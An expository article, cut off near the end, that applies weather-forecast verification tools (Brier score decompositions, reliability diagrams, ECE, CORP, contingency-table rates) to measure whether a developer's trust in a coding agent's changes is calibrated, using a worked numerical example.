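# Scoring whether people's trust in AI agents is calibrated, with the tools of weather forecast verification

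## What is calibrated trust, and why treat it as a forecast?

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory control rooms, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call it the dominant framing of decisions that people make with the help of AI. It also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools, with limited human direction. Suppose a software developer has a coding agent that reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and hands over a finished change, and that it has handed over 1,000 changes so far. She doesn't have time to read them all closely, so she must choose some to accept unread. Each time she accepts one, she is in effect predicting that it is correct.

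Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that the agent will do the task correctly. Reliance is the act of using the agent's output, which for the developer means accepting a change without checking it. She overrelies when she accepts a wrong change, and underrelies when she rejects a correct one or spends an hour checking it. Appropriate reliance would mean relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers have turned this idea into several different metrics.

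Both errors are older than AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse*. Its counterpart, *disuse*, means rejecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

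A single bad acceptance does not prove that the developer trusted the agent too much, though. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for Europe's air traffic management organisation, describes a dispute over an experiment published in 1993, in which operators missed faults in an automated system. Researchers often cited the experiment as evidence of complacency, but Moray re-analysed it in 1999 and concluded that the operators had most probably behaved optimally. Somebody watching a machine that rarely fails is right to check it less often, and will then miss some failures. Similarly, a wet afternoon after a forecast of a 10% chance of rain does not make the forecast a bad one, and only a long run of such forecasts can show whether 10% was the right number.

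### When trust and reliance come apart

People tend to rely on automation they trust, but not always. Lee and See explain why using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The developer may accept forty changes late on a Friday despite thinking poorly of the agent, or read every change from an agent she thinks highly of because her employer requires it. Her view of her own skill also matters. Kelly and colleagues summarise experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators' use of automatic control depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine.

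A questionnaire about trust is a weak guide to whether people will rely on a system, and a weaker one to whether they will rely on it when they should. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman whose result was the opposite of what a complacency scale would predict. When the automation's failure rate stayed constant, people who scored high on the scale caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that users can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, with no objective sign that they rely on it appropriately.

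### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use a graph to show when trust in automation is appropriate. The horizontal axis is the automation's capability and the vertical axis is the person's trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches capability, so well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

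The account includes resolution as well as calibration, because a person can be right on average and still be of little use as a judge. Resolution is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. For example, a developer with poor resolution feels "pretty good" about every change, whether the agent corrected a spelling mistake or rewrote the code that takes payments.

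Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts or distrusts particular functions and modes of a system instead of the system as a whole. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments by Muir and Moray on a simulated industrial plant. When a pump's display performed badly, participants also lost trust in that pump's control system, which was working well, but their distrust did not spread to other, independent pumps of a similar kind. They distinguished between pumps better than between the functions of one pump. We shouldn't assume that this carries over to coding agents, but if it does, a developer who has had problems with an agent's database work might start rereading the documentation it writes too.

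Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, including changes caused by a new situation. Lee and Moray built a statistical model of when operators would take over from the automation, and in some cases it accounted for over 80% of the variance. In that model, only the one or two most recent experiences affected an operator's trust during a session. Reacting this quickly helps if the last failure signals a real change in the machine, but if the failure was random, the operator's trust changes when the machine's ability hasn't.

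Lee and See credit the notion of resolution to a 1998 paper by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman. Where Lee and See define the term, they do not say whether it came from research on how people judge probabilities. By 1998, meteorologists had used the word in a closely related sense for 25 years, so borrowing is plausible, but the shared word does not prove it.

The graph is hard to use in practice because its axes have no common unit. Suppose the developer rates her trust at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. We can't tell from data about the agent whether 5 was too high, because nobody has said what share of correct changes a 5 stands for. Probability can serve as the common unit. If she gives each of a hundred changes an 80% chance of being correct, about eighty of them should be correct, and we can check by counting. A 1985 definition by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, one of the older ones that Lee and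 See collect, already describes trust as an expectation tied to the "subjective probability" a person gives to future events.

### How meteorologists examine a forecast

Forecast verification is the set of methods that meteorologists use to compare forecasts with what happened. Weather services had good reason to develop these methods because they issue probabilities every day and soon see the outcomes. Other fields borrow the methods too. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), a paper on decoding imagined movements from brain signals, takes its scoring from forecast verification and says that the atmospheric sciences have perhaps developed it furthest.

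In 1950 Glenn Brier published a short paper in *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts by the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A single score can rank forecasters, but it doesn't show what a poor forecaster is doing wrong. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), Sanders first split the score into two parts, and a further split of one part produced the three components of uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Allan Murphy's 1973 paper is the usual reference for the three-part version.

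Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that this split extends beyond squared errors. Any strictly proper score, meaning one on which forecasters do best by stating exactly what they believe, breaks down into terms for reliability and resolution. Reliability and resolution are therefore properties of the forecasts themselves, whichever proper score we use.

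In 1987, Murphy and Robert Winkler proposed looking at the whole joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, that is, at how often each forecast occurred together with each outcome. For the developer, this is a table of counts with a row for each level of confidence she stated, a column for correct changes and a column for incorrect ones. The rows show, for example, how many of the changes to which she gave 90% were correct, which tests whether her probabilities match how often she is right. The columns show how confident she was in the changes that turned out correct and in those that turned out wrong. Comparing them tests whether her confidence differs between good and bad work, which verification specialists call discrimination. Every score in the field summarizes this table and loses some of its information.

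Both readings matter because a forecaster can pass the first test and fail the second completely. Suppose a forecaster announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), which applies these methods to match predictions, points out that such a forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and that no other forecast has both properties. A developer who knew the agent's overall success rate and quoted it for every change would be in the same position. Her confidence would be calibrated, but it would not help her choose which changes to read.

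### From rain to code changes

Carrying these methods over to trust takes a handful of substitutions.

| Weather forecasting | Trust in an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The forecaster | The person who decides whether to rely on the agent |
| The event: rain tomorrow | The event: "this output is correct" |
| The forecast: a stated probability of rain | The person's stated confidence, or the act of relying |
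| The observation: it rained or stayed dry | The finding that the output was correct or incorrect |
| The long-run frequency of rain | Agent accuracy: the share of the agent's outputs that are correct |

Of the two kinds of forecast in the third row, stated confidence is more informative because it is a probability, so all of the meteorologists' methods apply to it. Accepting a change is a yes-or-no act that depends on both the developer's confidence in the change and what she stands to lose if it is wrong. She might sensibly accept a change to an internal help page at 70% confidence and refuse one to the payment code at 95%. However, acts are what most companies could observe. Benk and Sokol note that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. Such a count alone cannot show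 whether people followed the right predictions.

The word "reliability" has different meanings in engineering and forecast verification. In engineering, it means how dependably a machine works, so more is better. Kelly and colleagues use it this way when they call reliability a property of the automation and trust a property of the human. In forecast verification, reliability is a property of the forecasts, which here are the human's. As a part of the Brier score, it measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies, so 0 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. If an agent gets half its work wrong and the developer says "50%" every time, the agent is unreliable in the engineering sense, but her forecasts are perfectly reliable in the meteorological sense. Calling the machine's dependability "agent accuracy" avoids the confusion.

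The meaning of resolution also changes, though less visibly. Suppose another reviewer gives 70% confidence to documentation changes, nearly all of which are correct, and 65% to database changes, about half of which are wrong. On Lee and See's graph this is poor resolution, because a large difference in capability has produced a tiny difference in trust. Murphy's definition counts it as good resolution, because the two confidence levels go with very different observed frequencies, however close the levels are to each other. The reviewer scores badly on reliability instead, since 70% is too low and 65% too high. Murphy's definition seems more useful because it distinguishes this reviewer, who already knows which changes are risky and only needs to learn better numbers, from someone who can't tell the two kinds of change apart and needs different help.

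The Brier score has no separate component for specificity, but one can test it by filling in separate tables of counts. Functional specificity requires a table for each type of change, and temporal specificity requires one for each period or each version of the agent.

A stated probability that a change is correct also leaves out part of what Lee and See mean by trust. For them, trust is partly a feeling about the agent, and it depends on how the automation works and what its designers meant it for, as well as on its performance. The probability captures only the expectation, and in their scheme it may be closer to a belief than to an attitude. This probably matters little for deciding which changes to read, since the expectation is the part that experience can show to be wrong.

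Benk and Sokol raise the more serious objection that trust calibration presupposes an oracle that can judge whether the AI's output is correct. In their example, a hiker in a storm asks a decision tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. Someone can check whether the path was shorter, but there may be no answer everybody would accept about whether taking it was the right decision. This objection limits the method but doesn't defeat it. Forecast verification needs an event whose outcome someone can later determine, so it can't score work that nobody can mark right or wrong. "The tests pass and the change meets the ticket's requirements" is much closer to such an event than "this was good advice".

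### How much of this exists already

Nobody appears to have applied the full set of forecast verification tools to people's confidence in AI agents and the actions they take, treating people as the forecasters and the correctness of an agent's work as the event. The relevant literature is scattered over several fields, so such a paper may well exist. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) calls even the broader relationship between calibration, AI-assisted decisions and trust relatively under-explored.

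*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) comes closest to this approach. It states that deciding when to defer to a model is a probabilistic judgment. In its experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after seeing the predictions of a neural network that was right 94% of the time. The researchers scored the estimates with Murphy's reliability and resolution. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted, and that group's reliability component improved from about .063 to .041 in a later test without the AI. Reliability hardly changed in the two groups that saw more certain probabilities or bare yes-or-no predictions. Resolution rose slightly in the first group, but not credibly more than in the others. The first group had learned to be less sure of themselves,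 but showed little sign of having become better at telling the cells apart. The study applied forecast verification to people who work with an AI, but it scored their estimates of whether a cell was cancerous, not their confidence that the network was right.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) applies Murphy's three components to AI agents, but there the agents are the forecasters, predicting events traded on prediction markets. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures what users do, and comes close to measuring discrimination in the meteorological sense. It reports how often users accepted correct answers from an AI and, separately, how often they accepted incorrect ones. With two of the explanation types, users accepted 74% and 75% of the correct answers. The paper points out that neither rate is enough on its own, because a user who judged every answer to be wrong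 would have the lowest false trust.

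## How does the Brier score separate honest confidence from the ability to tell cases apart?

As an illustration, suppose the developer writes down how likely she thinks each of the agent's 1,000 changes is to be correct, and somebody later finds out which ones were. She gives 95% to 500 changes, of which 450 are correct; 80% to 300 changes, of which 225 are correct; and 50% to 200 changes, of which 125 are correct. Altogether 800 changes are correct, so the agent's accuracy is 80%.

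Her average confidence is 81.5%, very close to 80%, so on average she trusts the agent about as much as it deserves. But she was 95% sure of 50 of the 200 incorrect changes, and 125 of the changes she treated as coin tosses were correct. The Brier score reflects these misjudgments, which her average confidence hides, but we have to split the score into its components to see them.

### Why honesty gives the best score

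For a single change, the Brier score is the squared gap between the developer's confidence and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. If she says 95% and the change is correct, she scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If it is incorrect, she scores 0.95² = 0.9025. Her overall score is the average:

BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of changes, fᵢ is her confidence in change i, and yᵢ is the outcome. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. The original version in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so its scores ran from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones.

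Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. It is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out what the weather will do, so a badly designed score tempts people to say something other than what they think. To see why the squared error avoids this, suppose the developer believes that a change has probability p of being correct, and says f. She expects to score (1 − f)² with probability p, and f² with probability 1 − p. On average that is

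p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what she says. The term before it is zero if she says exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 95% to sound decisive, she expects 0.2725, which is worse.

If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same developer would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she could expect a better score by exaggerating. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that any forecast other than her honest one has a worse expected score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) contrasts it with a score that is only proper, which counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%. Under that score, no forecast has a better expected result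 than the honest one, but someone who says 51% and someone who says 99% get the same result.

A proper score removes one reason to misstate a belief, but it doesn't improve the belief. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier experiments in which neither proper scoring rules nor feedback about outcomes made people better calibrated. The incentive also works only if the developer cares about the score. If her manager reads her confidence figures as a sign of enthusiasm for the new tool, she has another reason to misstate her confidence.

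### Murphy's decomposition, step by step

The formula that shows why honesty pays also yields the decomposition. Take all the changes to which the developer gave the same confidence fₖ. Call their number nₖ and the share of them that were correct oₖ. Putting this observed share in the place of p gives the average score within the group:

(fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

For the changes she rated at 95%, the Brier score is 0.05² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0925. The 0.05² comes from saying 95% when 90% of the changes were good. The other 0.09 would remain even if she had said 90%, because the group contains both good and bad changes and she gave them all the same figure.

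Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its size, gives

BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ)

By 1963, Sanders had split the Brier score into two sums. The sum of squared gaps is reliability. According to *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), Sanders called the other sum "resolution", which is confusing because smaller values are better.

Murphy's version splits that other sum again. It is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. For any quantity, the total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. If ō is the overall share of correct changes, the total variance is ō(1 − ō), and so

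Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

Substituting this into the line for BS gives Murphy's result:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The numbers she stated affect only the reliability term. Resolution depends on how she sorted the changes into groups, and uncertainty depends only on the agent's accuracy.

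| Stated confidence | Changes | Correct | Observed frequency | Adds to reliability | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.001250 | 0.005000 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 0.000750 | 0.000750 |
| 50% | 200 | 125 | 62.5% | 0.003125 | 0.006125 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0.005125 | 0.011875 |

Uncertainty is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so her Brier score is 0.005125 − 0.011875 + 0.16 = 0.15325, or about 0.1533.

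Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains these terms more intuitively as differences between the scores of three forecasters. Here, the first is the developer, who scores 0.1533. The second sorts the changes into the same groups but gives the actual frequency for each group, saying 90%, 75% and 62.5% where she says 95%, 80% and 50%. That forecaster scores 0.1481. The third says 80% every time and scores 0.16. Reliability is how much the developer's errors in those percentages raise her score (0.1533 − 0.1481). Resolution is how much her sorting lowers the score of a forecaster who gives the right percentages (0.16 − 0.1481).

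### How good is 0.1533?

The figure means little by itself. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast, usually the constant one:

skill = 1 − BS / BS(reference)

The developer's skill score is 1 − 0.1533/0.16, or about 4%. Her judgments about individual changes make her Brier score only 4% better than that of a colleague who says "80%" every time without looking. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, which gives a skill of about 55%, though ten forecasts are far too few to prove much. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, warns that the skill score is unstable in small data sets and is not strictly proper. This makes it better for reporting results than for rewarding people.

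The decomposition also shows that her skill would rise from about 4% to about 7% if she learned the right numbers for her three groups. To improve further, she would have to sort the changes better. Perfect sorting, with every group all correct or all incorrect, would give a resolution of 0.16, compared with her 0.0119. Her trust is nearly right on average, but it carries little information about which changes are wrong.

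We need the uncertainty term when we compare people who work with different agents. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Of the first diagnostician's patients, 10% had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Constant forecasts of those rates would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475, so the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast despite the better score, and the second did slightly better than one. Similarly, a reviewer whose agent is right 95% of the time will get an excellent Brier score without paying much attention.

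The constant forecast can also be too easy to beat. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever one would sensibly use if the forecasts weren't available. He tests this on forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for continuous quantities. Using a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature as the reference, instead of the long-run distribution, lowered the resolution term from 0.079 to 0.043. If the developer's agent has been improving, its success rate over the past month may be a fairer reference than its rate over the whole year.

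The mix of work raises a similar problem. Suppose she gives 95% to documentation changes and 50% to database changes without reading either. She will show some resolution, but only because she knows the type of change. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the standard decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain. "This change is correct" could count as one class of event or several. The separate tables that test functional specificity are a simple precaution here too.

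### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the stated probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. The developer's diagram has three points. Those at 95% and 80% confidence lie 5 percentage points below the diagonal, and the one at 50% lies 12.5 percentage points above it.

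So she is overconfident about the changes she likes and underconfident about the ones she doesn't. These errors largely cancel in the average, which is why 81.5% looked so good. The diagram also shows that calibration training should start with the changes at 50%, which are the smallest group but account for 61% of her reliability term.

Resolution appears in the diagram as the steepness of the points. If the points lie along a flat line, the event happens equally often whatever the forecaster says. The developer's points rise from 62.5% to 90% as her confidence rises from 50% to 95%, which is a gentler slope than the diagonal. Many diagrams include a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the overall frequency. Points between this line and the diagonal raise the skill score. The developer's changes at 80% contribute nothing to her skill score, because they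 add the same amount to resolution and reliability.

A good diagram also shows how many forecasts lie behind each point. Brier saw the need for this in 1950, in a paper that included a table of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster gave a probability below 20%, and only 50% of the time when the forecaster gave 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, but added that even a close match between stated and observed probabilities wouldn't show how useful the forecasts were. To judge that, we need to know how often the forecaster used each part of the scale, because the most useful forecasts are usually those near 0 or 1.

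### Two ways to split the same table

The reliability diagram reads the table of counts by its rows, and discrimination depends on its columns. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, express the two readings as two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

P(forecast and outcome) = P(outcome | forecast) × P(forecast)

P(forecast and outcome) = P(forecast | outcome) × P(outcome)

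The calibration–refinement factorization starts from the forecast. Refinement is how the forecaster spread the forecasts over the scale. The likelihood–base rate factorization starts from the outcome, and the base rate here is the agent's accuracy. Both factorizations contain all the information in the table of counts.

| Stated confidence | Share correct at this confidence | Share of the 800 correct changes | Share of the 200 incorrect changes |
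|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 56% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 28% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 16% | 37.5% |

Reliability and resolution use the "share correct" column, while discrimination, hit rates and the signal detection measures d′ and AUC use the two columns to its right. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) gives a simple measure of discrimination, the average forecast when the event happened minus the average when it didn't. The developer's average confidence was 83.75% for correct changes and 72.5% for incorrect ones, a difference of about 11 percentage points.

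Brown applies this measure to forecasts of aircraft icing by two experienced forecasters. Their forecasts for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 52%, and icing occurred 52% of the time. Their short-term forecasts averaged 46%, but icing occurred only 35% of the time. Although their average was further off, the short-term forecasts were about twice as good at telling icing from no icing. The average forecast differed between cases with and without icing by 29 points in the short term and by only 14 points at the longer range.

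Resolution and discrimination usually rise and fall together, but they respond differently when the agent is updated. Suppose a new version of the coding agent is 95% accurate, and the developer reacts to correct and incorrect changes just as she did before, so her discrimination stays the same. The changes she rates 50% likely to be correct are now correct about 89% of the time, because far fewer changes are bad. Her calibration at that level is therefore much worse. Her resolution also falls, from 0.0119 to about 0.001, because outcomes vary much less. Real people may react differently to a better agent, but calibration still depends on both the person and the version of the agent, so a good result with one version may not carry over to the next.

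The direction of conditioning also explains why resolution in Lee and See's sense differs from Murphy's. Theirs describes how much trust varies with the automation's capability, while Murphy's measures how much outcomes vary with stated confidence. If the developer's three confidence levels corresponded to three types of change, capability would run from 62.5% to 90% and her trust from 50% to 95%. Her trust would spread over a wider range than the capability, so her resolution in Lee and See's sense would not be poor. Yet her Murphy resolution is still only 0.0119 out of a possible 0.16. Lee and See's definition is closer to discrimination in its direction, but it conditions on how capable the automation is and not on whether a particular output was correct.

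### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often report expected calibration error (ECE) in place of reliability. It uses the same gaps between stated confidence and observed frequency, but averages their sizes without squaring them:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − oₖ|

The developer's ECE is 0.065, which means that her stated confidence is on average 6.5 percentage points away from the observed frequency. That is easier to understand than a reliability of 0.0051. Reliability also gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the changes at 50% make up 61% of her reliability term but only 38% of her ECE. Often the choice between the two measures won't matter much. In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, ECE fell by 0.046 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and did not fall in the others, and reliability showed the same pattern.

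ECE's more serious drawback is that it has no companion term for resolution. A developer who says 80% about every change gets an ECE of zero, so she could earn a bonus based on ECE without reading any code. Yates complained in 1982 that research on probability judgment emphasized calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important aspects of performance. Work on "calibrated trust" in AI is open to the same complaint when it reports only calibration. Even professional weather forecasters, whom people often hold up as models of calibration, do less well on resolution. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1992) found that rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination.

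### The trouble with bins

The developer used only three numbers, so her forecasts were already grouped. If she had used a slider from 0 to 100, she might have chosen some values only once or twice. An analyst would then have had to group the forecasts into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and the results would have depended on the choice of bins.

Suppose the changes at 95% stay separate but the other 500 go into a single bin. Her average confidence in that bin is 68%, and 70% of the changes in it are correct, so she looks almost perfectly calibrated there. Her reliability term falls from 0.0051 to 0.0015 and her ECE from 0.065 to 0.035. Her forecasts haven't improved, but the wide bin lets her overconfidence at 80% cancel her underconfidence at 50%.

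The components also no longer add up to her Brier score of 0.1533. They sum to 0.1515 because, as Siegert explains, replacing each forecast with its bin's average creates a new set of forecasts, and the components describe that set. Computing reliability as a difference between scores, using her original forecasts, makes the components add up to her score again.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If every change has its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum of 0.16, which makes the developer look able to tell every good change from every bad one, even if she picked her numbers at random.

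Dimitriadis and colleagues show that this happens with real forecasts too. They plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got drastically different diagrams. Someone could try several numbers of bins and keep the most flattering diagram.

Their method, called CORP, chooses the bins automatically. It assumes that the observed frequency should never fall as stated confidence rises. The algorithm lists the observed frequencies in order of stated confidence, from lowest to highest. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and uses their combined frequency, repeating this until no drops remain. (Statisticians call the result isotonic regression and the procedure the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.) If only 180 of the 300 changes at 80% had been correct, their frequency would be 60%, below the 62.5%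 for changes at 50%. The algorithm would merge the two groups into one with a frequency of 61%. The merged group would appear on the diagram as a flat stretch, and each flat stretch is in effect a bin.

CORP then splits the score much as Siegert does, into miscalibration, discrimination (which corresponds to Murphy's resolution) and uncertainty. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that these terms equal Murphy's when the observed frequencies already rise with stated confidence. The developer's frequencies rise from 62.5% to 75% to 90%, so CORP gives her the same figures as the table.

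The results for Niamey show why the components should be separated. A leading European forecasting system scored 0.266, which is worse than the 0.244 for a constant forecast, while a forecast based on past climate scored 0.234. The European system had better discrimination than the climate-based forecast (0.044 against 0.032), but it lost because its miscalibration was 0.066, against 0.022. If the probabilities in both forecasts were corrected, the European system would have scored 0.200 and the climate-based forecast 0.212. Both corrected scores are better than should be expected on new days, because the correction was fitted to the same 86 days it was scored on. Anybody who chose by raw score would have rejected the more informative system. A company could make the same mistake by rejecting a reviewer who knows which changes are risky but states the wrong probabilities.

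CORP's assumption that the true curve never goes down deserves some suspicion when the forecasters are people judging an AI. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when the curve does go down somewhere. Dimitriadis and colleagues reply that practitioners routinely dismiss such dips as artifacts. That is reasonable for weather models, but a person could be more confident in worse work, for example because long, polished explanations impress her. CORP would flatten the resulting dip, even though it would be the most important thing in the data. It seems wise to plot the raw frequencies alongside the CORP curve, at least where there are enough changes at each confidence level.

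### Yates's version for human judges

Yates, a psychologist who studied how people make forecasts, proposed a decomposition that needs no bins at all. It uses only averages, variances and the covariance between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = ō(1 − ō) + (f̄ − ō)² + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, y)

Here f̄ is the average forecast. For the developer, the terms are 0.16 + 0.000225 + 0.029025 − 0.036 = 0.15325.

Yates calls the squared difference between average confidence and agent accuracy "reliability-in-the-large". Here it is only 0.000225, because her average confidence of 81.5% is close to the agent's accuracy of 80%. Comparing average trust with average accuracy can measure only this term. The covariance is higher when she gives higher confidence to correct changes, and Yates regards it as central to forecasting skill. Hers is 0.018, which is the 11-point difference in her average confidence between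 correct and incorrect changes, multiplied by the uncertainty of 0.16.

The variance term counts against her because varying one's confidence raises the Brier score unless the variation follows the outcomes. Yates calculates the smallest variance that could produce the observed covariance and treats the rest as excess, a sign that the forecaster is responding to things unrelated to the event. By this measure, 93% of the variance in the developer's confidence is excess, but the share would still be about 93% if she learned the right numbers for her three groups and became perfectly calibrated. To have no excess, she would have to give one number to all correct changes and another to all incorrect ones, which requires perfect foresight. Merkle and Hartman also find this component hard to compare between forecasters because it depends on the others. The covariance and the reliability-in-the-large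 are easier to interpret.

Yates also studied human forecasters and found that they tended to answer 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. How much they thought they knew was only minimally related to how good their forecasts were. The developer may also be answering 50% when she feels she knows little, as with the 200 changes she rated that way. If she had no information about a change, her best forecast would be the agent's overall success rate of 80%. But those 200 changes were correct only 62.5% of the time, so her doubts were informative, even though 50% was too low.

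## What can be scored if people only accept or reject the agent's work?

Coding agents usually let developers approve a change but not enter a probability that it is correct. A company that wants to know how well its developers judge an agent will therefore have little more than a record of what they accepted. Suppose the developer checks the 200 changes she rated at 50% and accepts the other 800, which she rated at 95% or 80%, without checking them. The company sees these decisions but not her ratings. If somebody later finds out which changes were correct, the company can sort the decisions into a table with four cells, according to whether she checked the change and whether it was correct.

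| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 675 (hits) | 125 (false alarms) | 800 |
| Checked | 125 (misses) | 75 (correct negatives) | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The terms "hit", "false alarm" and "miss" come from forecast verification. Accepting a change counts as a forecast that it is correct, so a hit is a correct change that the user accepted. A false alarm is a wrong change that the user accepted, though the name may suggest a needless check. A miss is a correct change that the user checked needlessly.

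Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate is the share of correct changes that she accepted, 675/800 or 0.84. The false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect changes that she accepted, 125/200 or 0.625.

Meteorologists also use a false-alarm *ratio*, which is easy to confuse with the rate. Here it is the share of accepted changes that were wrong, 125/800 or about 16%. The company may care more about the ratio, since it shows how much of the unread code is bad. But the ratio depends heavily on the agent. Someone who accepted every change without judging it would have a ratio of 20% with this agent and 5% with an agent that was right 95% of the time.

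### An acceptance rate that looks perfect

Frequency bias is the number of times a forecaster predicted an event divided by the number of times it happened. For the developer, it is the number of changes she accepted divided by the number that were correct, 800/800 = 1.00, which is the ideal value. The agent was right 80% of the time and she accepted 80% of its changes, but those included 125 of the 200 wrong ones.

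*Forecast verification* warns that frequency bias compares only the totals and does not measure how well forecasts correspond to what happened. Four reviewers could each accept 800 of these changes with very different results:

| Reviewer | Correct changes accepted | Incorrect changes accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer | 675 | 125 | 250 |
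| Accepts 80% at random | 640 | 160 | 320 |
| Worst possible judge | 600 | 200 | 400 |

A wrong decision here means accepting an incorrect change or checking a correct one. All four reviewers have a frequency bias of exactly 1.

The acceptance rate is still a popular measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI tools that help people search for homes, lists it under trust calibration and defines it as the share of the AI's recommendations that users act on without modification, for example by touring a recommended house. The framework advises against reading the rate alone. If many people accept recommendations and then find that the houses don't suit them, they are relying on the tool too much.

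Experiments have the same problem if they only vary how trustworthy the AI is and measure how much people rely on it. Benk and Sokol describe this as the typical test. Suppose participants accept 80% of the changes made by an agent that is right 80% of the time, and 95% of those made by an agent that is right 95% of the time. They have evidently noticed which agent is better, but they could produce the same figures by choosing at random which of each agent's changes to accept.

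### Finley's tornadoes and the Peirce skill score

An alternative is to count right decisions. The developer made 750, or 75%. She would have scored higher on this count, with 800, if she had accepted every change without looking at it.

Meteorologists faced this problem in 1884, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

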